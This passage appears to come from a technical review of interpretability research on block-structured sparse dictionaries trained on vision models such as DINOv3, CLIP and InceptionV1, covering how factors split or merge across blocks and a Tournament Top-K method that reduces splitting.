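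Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same factor early, and their subspaces became more alike before moving apart. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent factors from splitting. Allowing more active blocks made splits more common, and with eight active instead of four, every factor was split.

*Tournament Top-K* stops two overlapping blocks from being active for the same input. The block with the larger norm wins for that input, and if the overlap grows large enough, the block with more wins takes over permanently. On data in which factors tended to occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 percent.

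They also found the opposite error, in which up to three one-dimensional factors shared one three-dimensional block. Giving the blocks different sizes did not solve this, because factors settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. A 16-dimensional block in InceptionV1 has much more room for such mergers.

Splits also occur in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They found blocks dedicated to properties such as colour and orientation in rendered images. But most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. They describe these experiments only briefly and report no numbers for the splitting.

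Chang and Krutsylo found that, for objects in DINOv3, one selected block of a Vanilla BSF reproduced 23 percent of the difference between an object's activations and those of its surroundings, and four blocks reproduced 45 percent. Some spread across blocks is expected, since an object has many properties and each could have its own block. Training with object labels raised the share for one block to 43 percent.

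Jerpelea and Ananthram did not repeat the curve, lighting or description-length experiments, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those findings. They do suggest two checks on the curve block: retraining the BSF with other random seeds, and searching the rest of the dictionary for blocks that also respond to the drawn curves.
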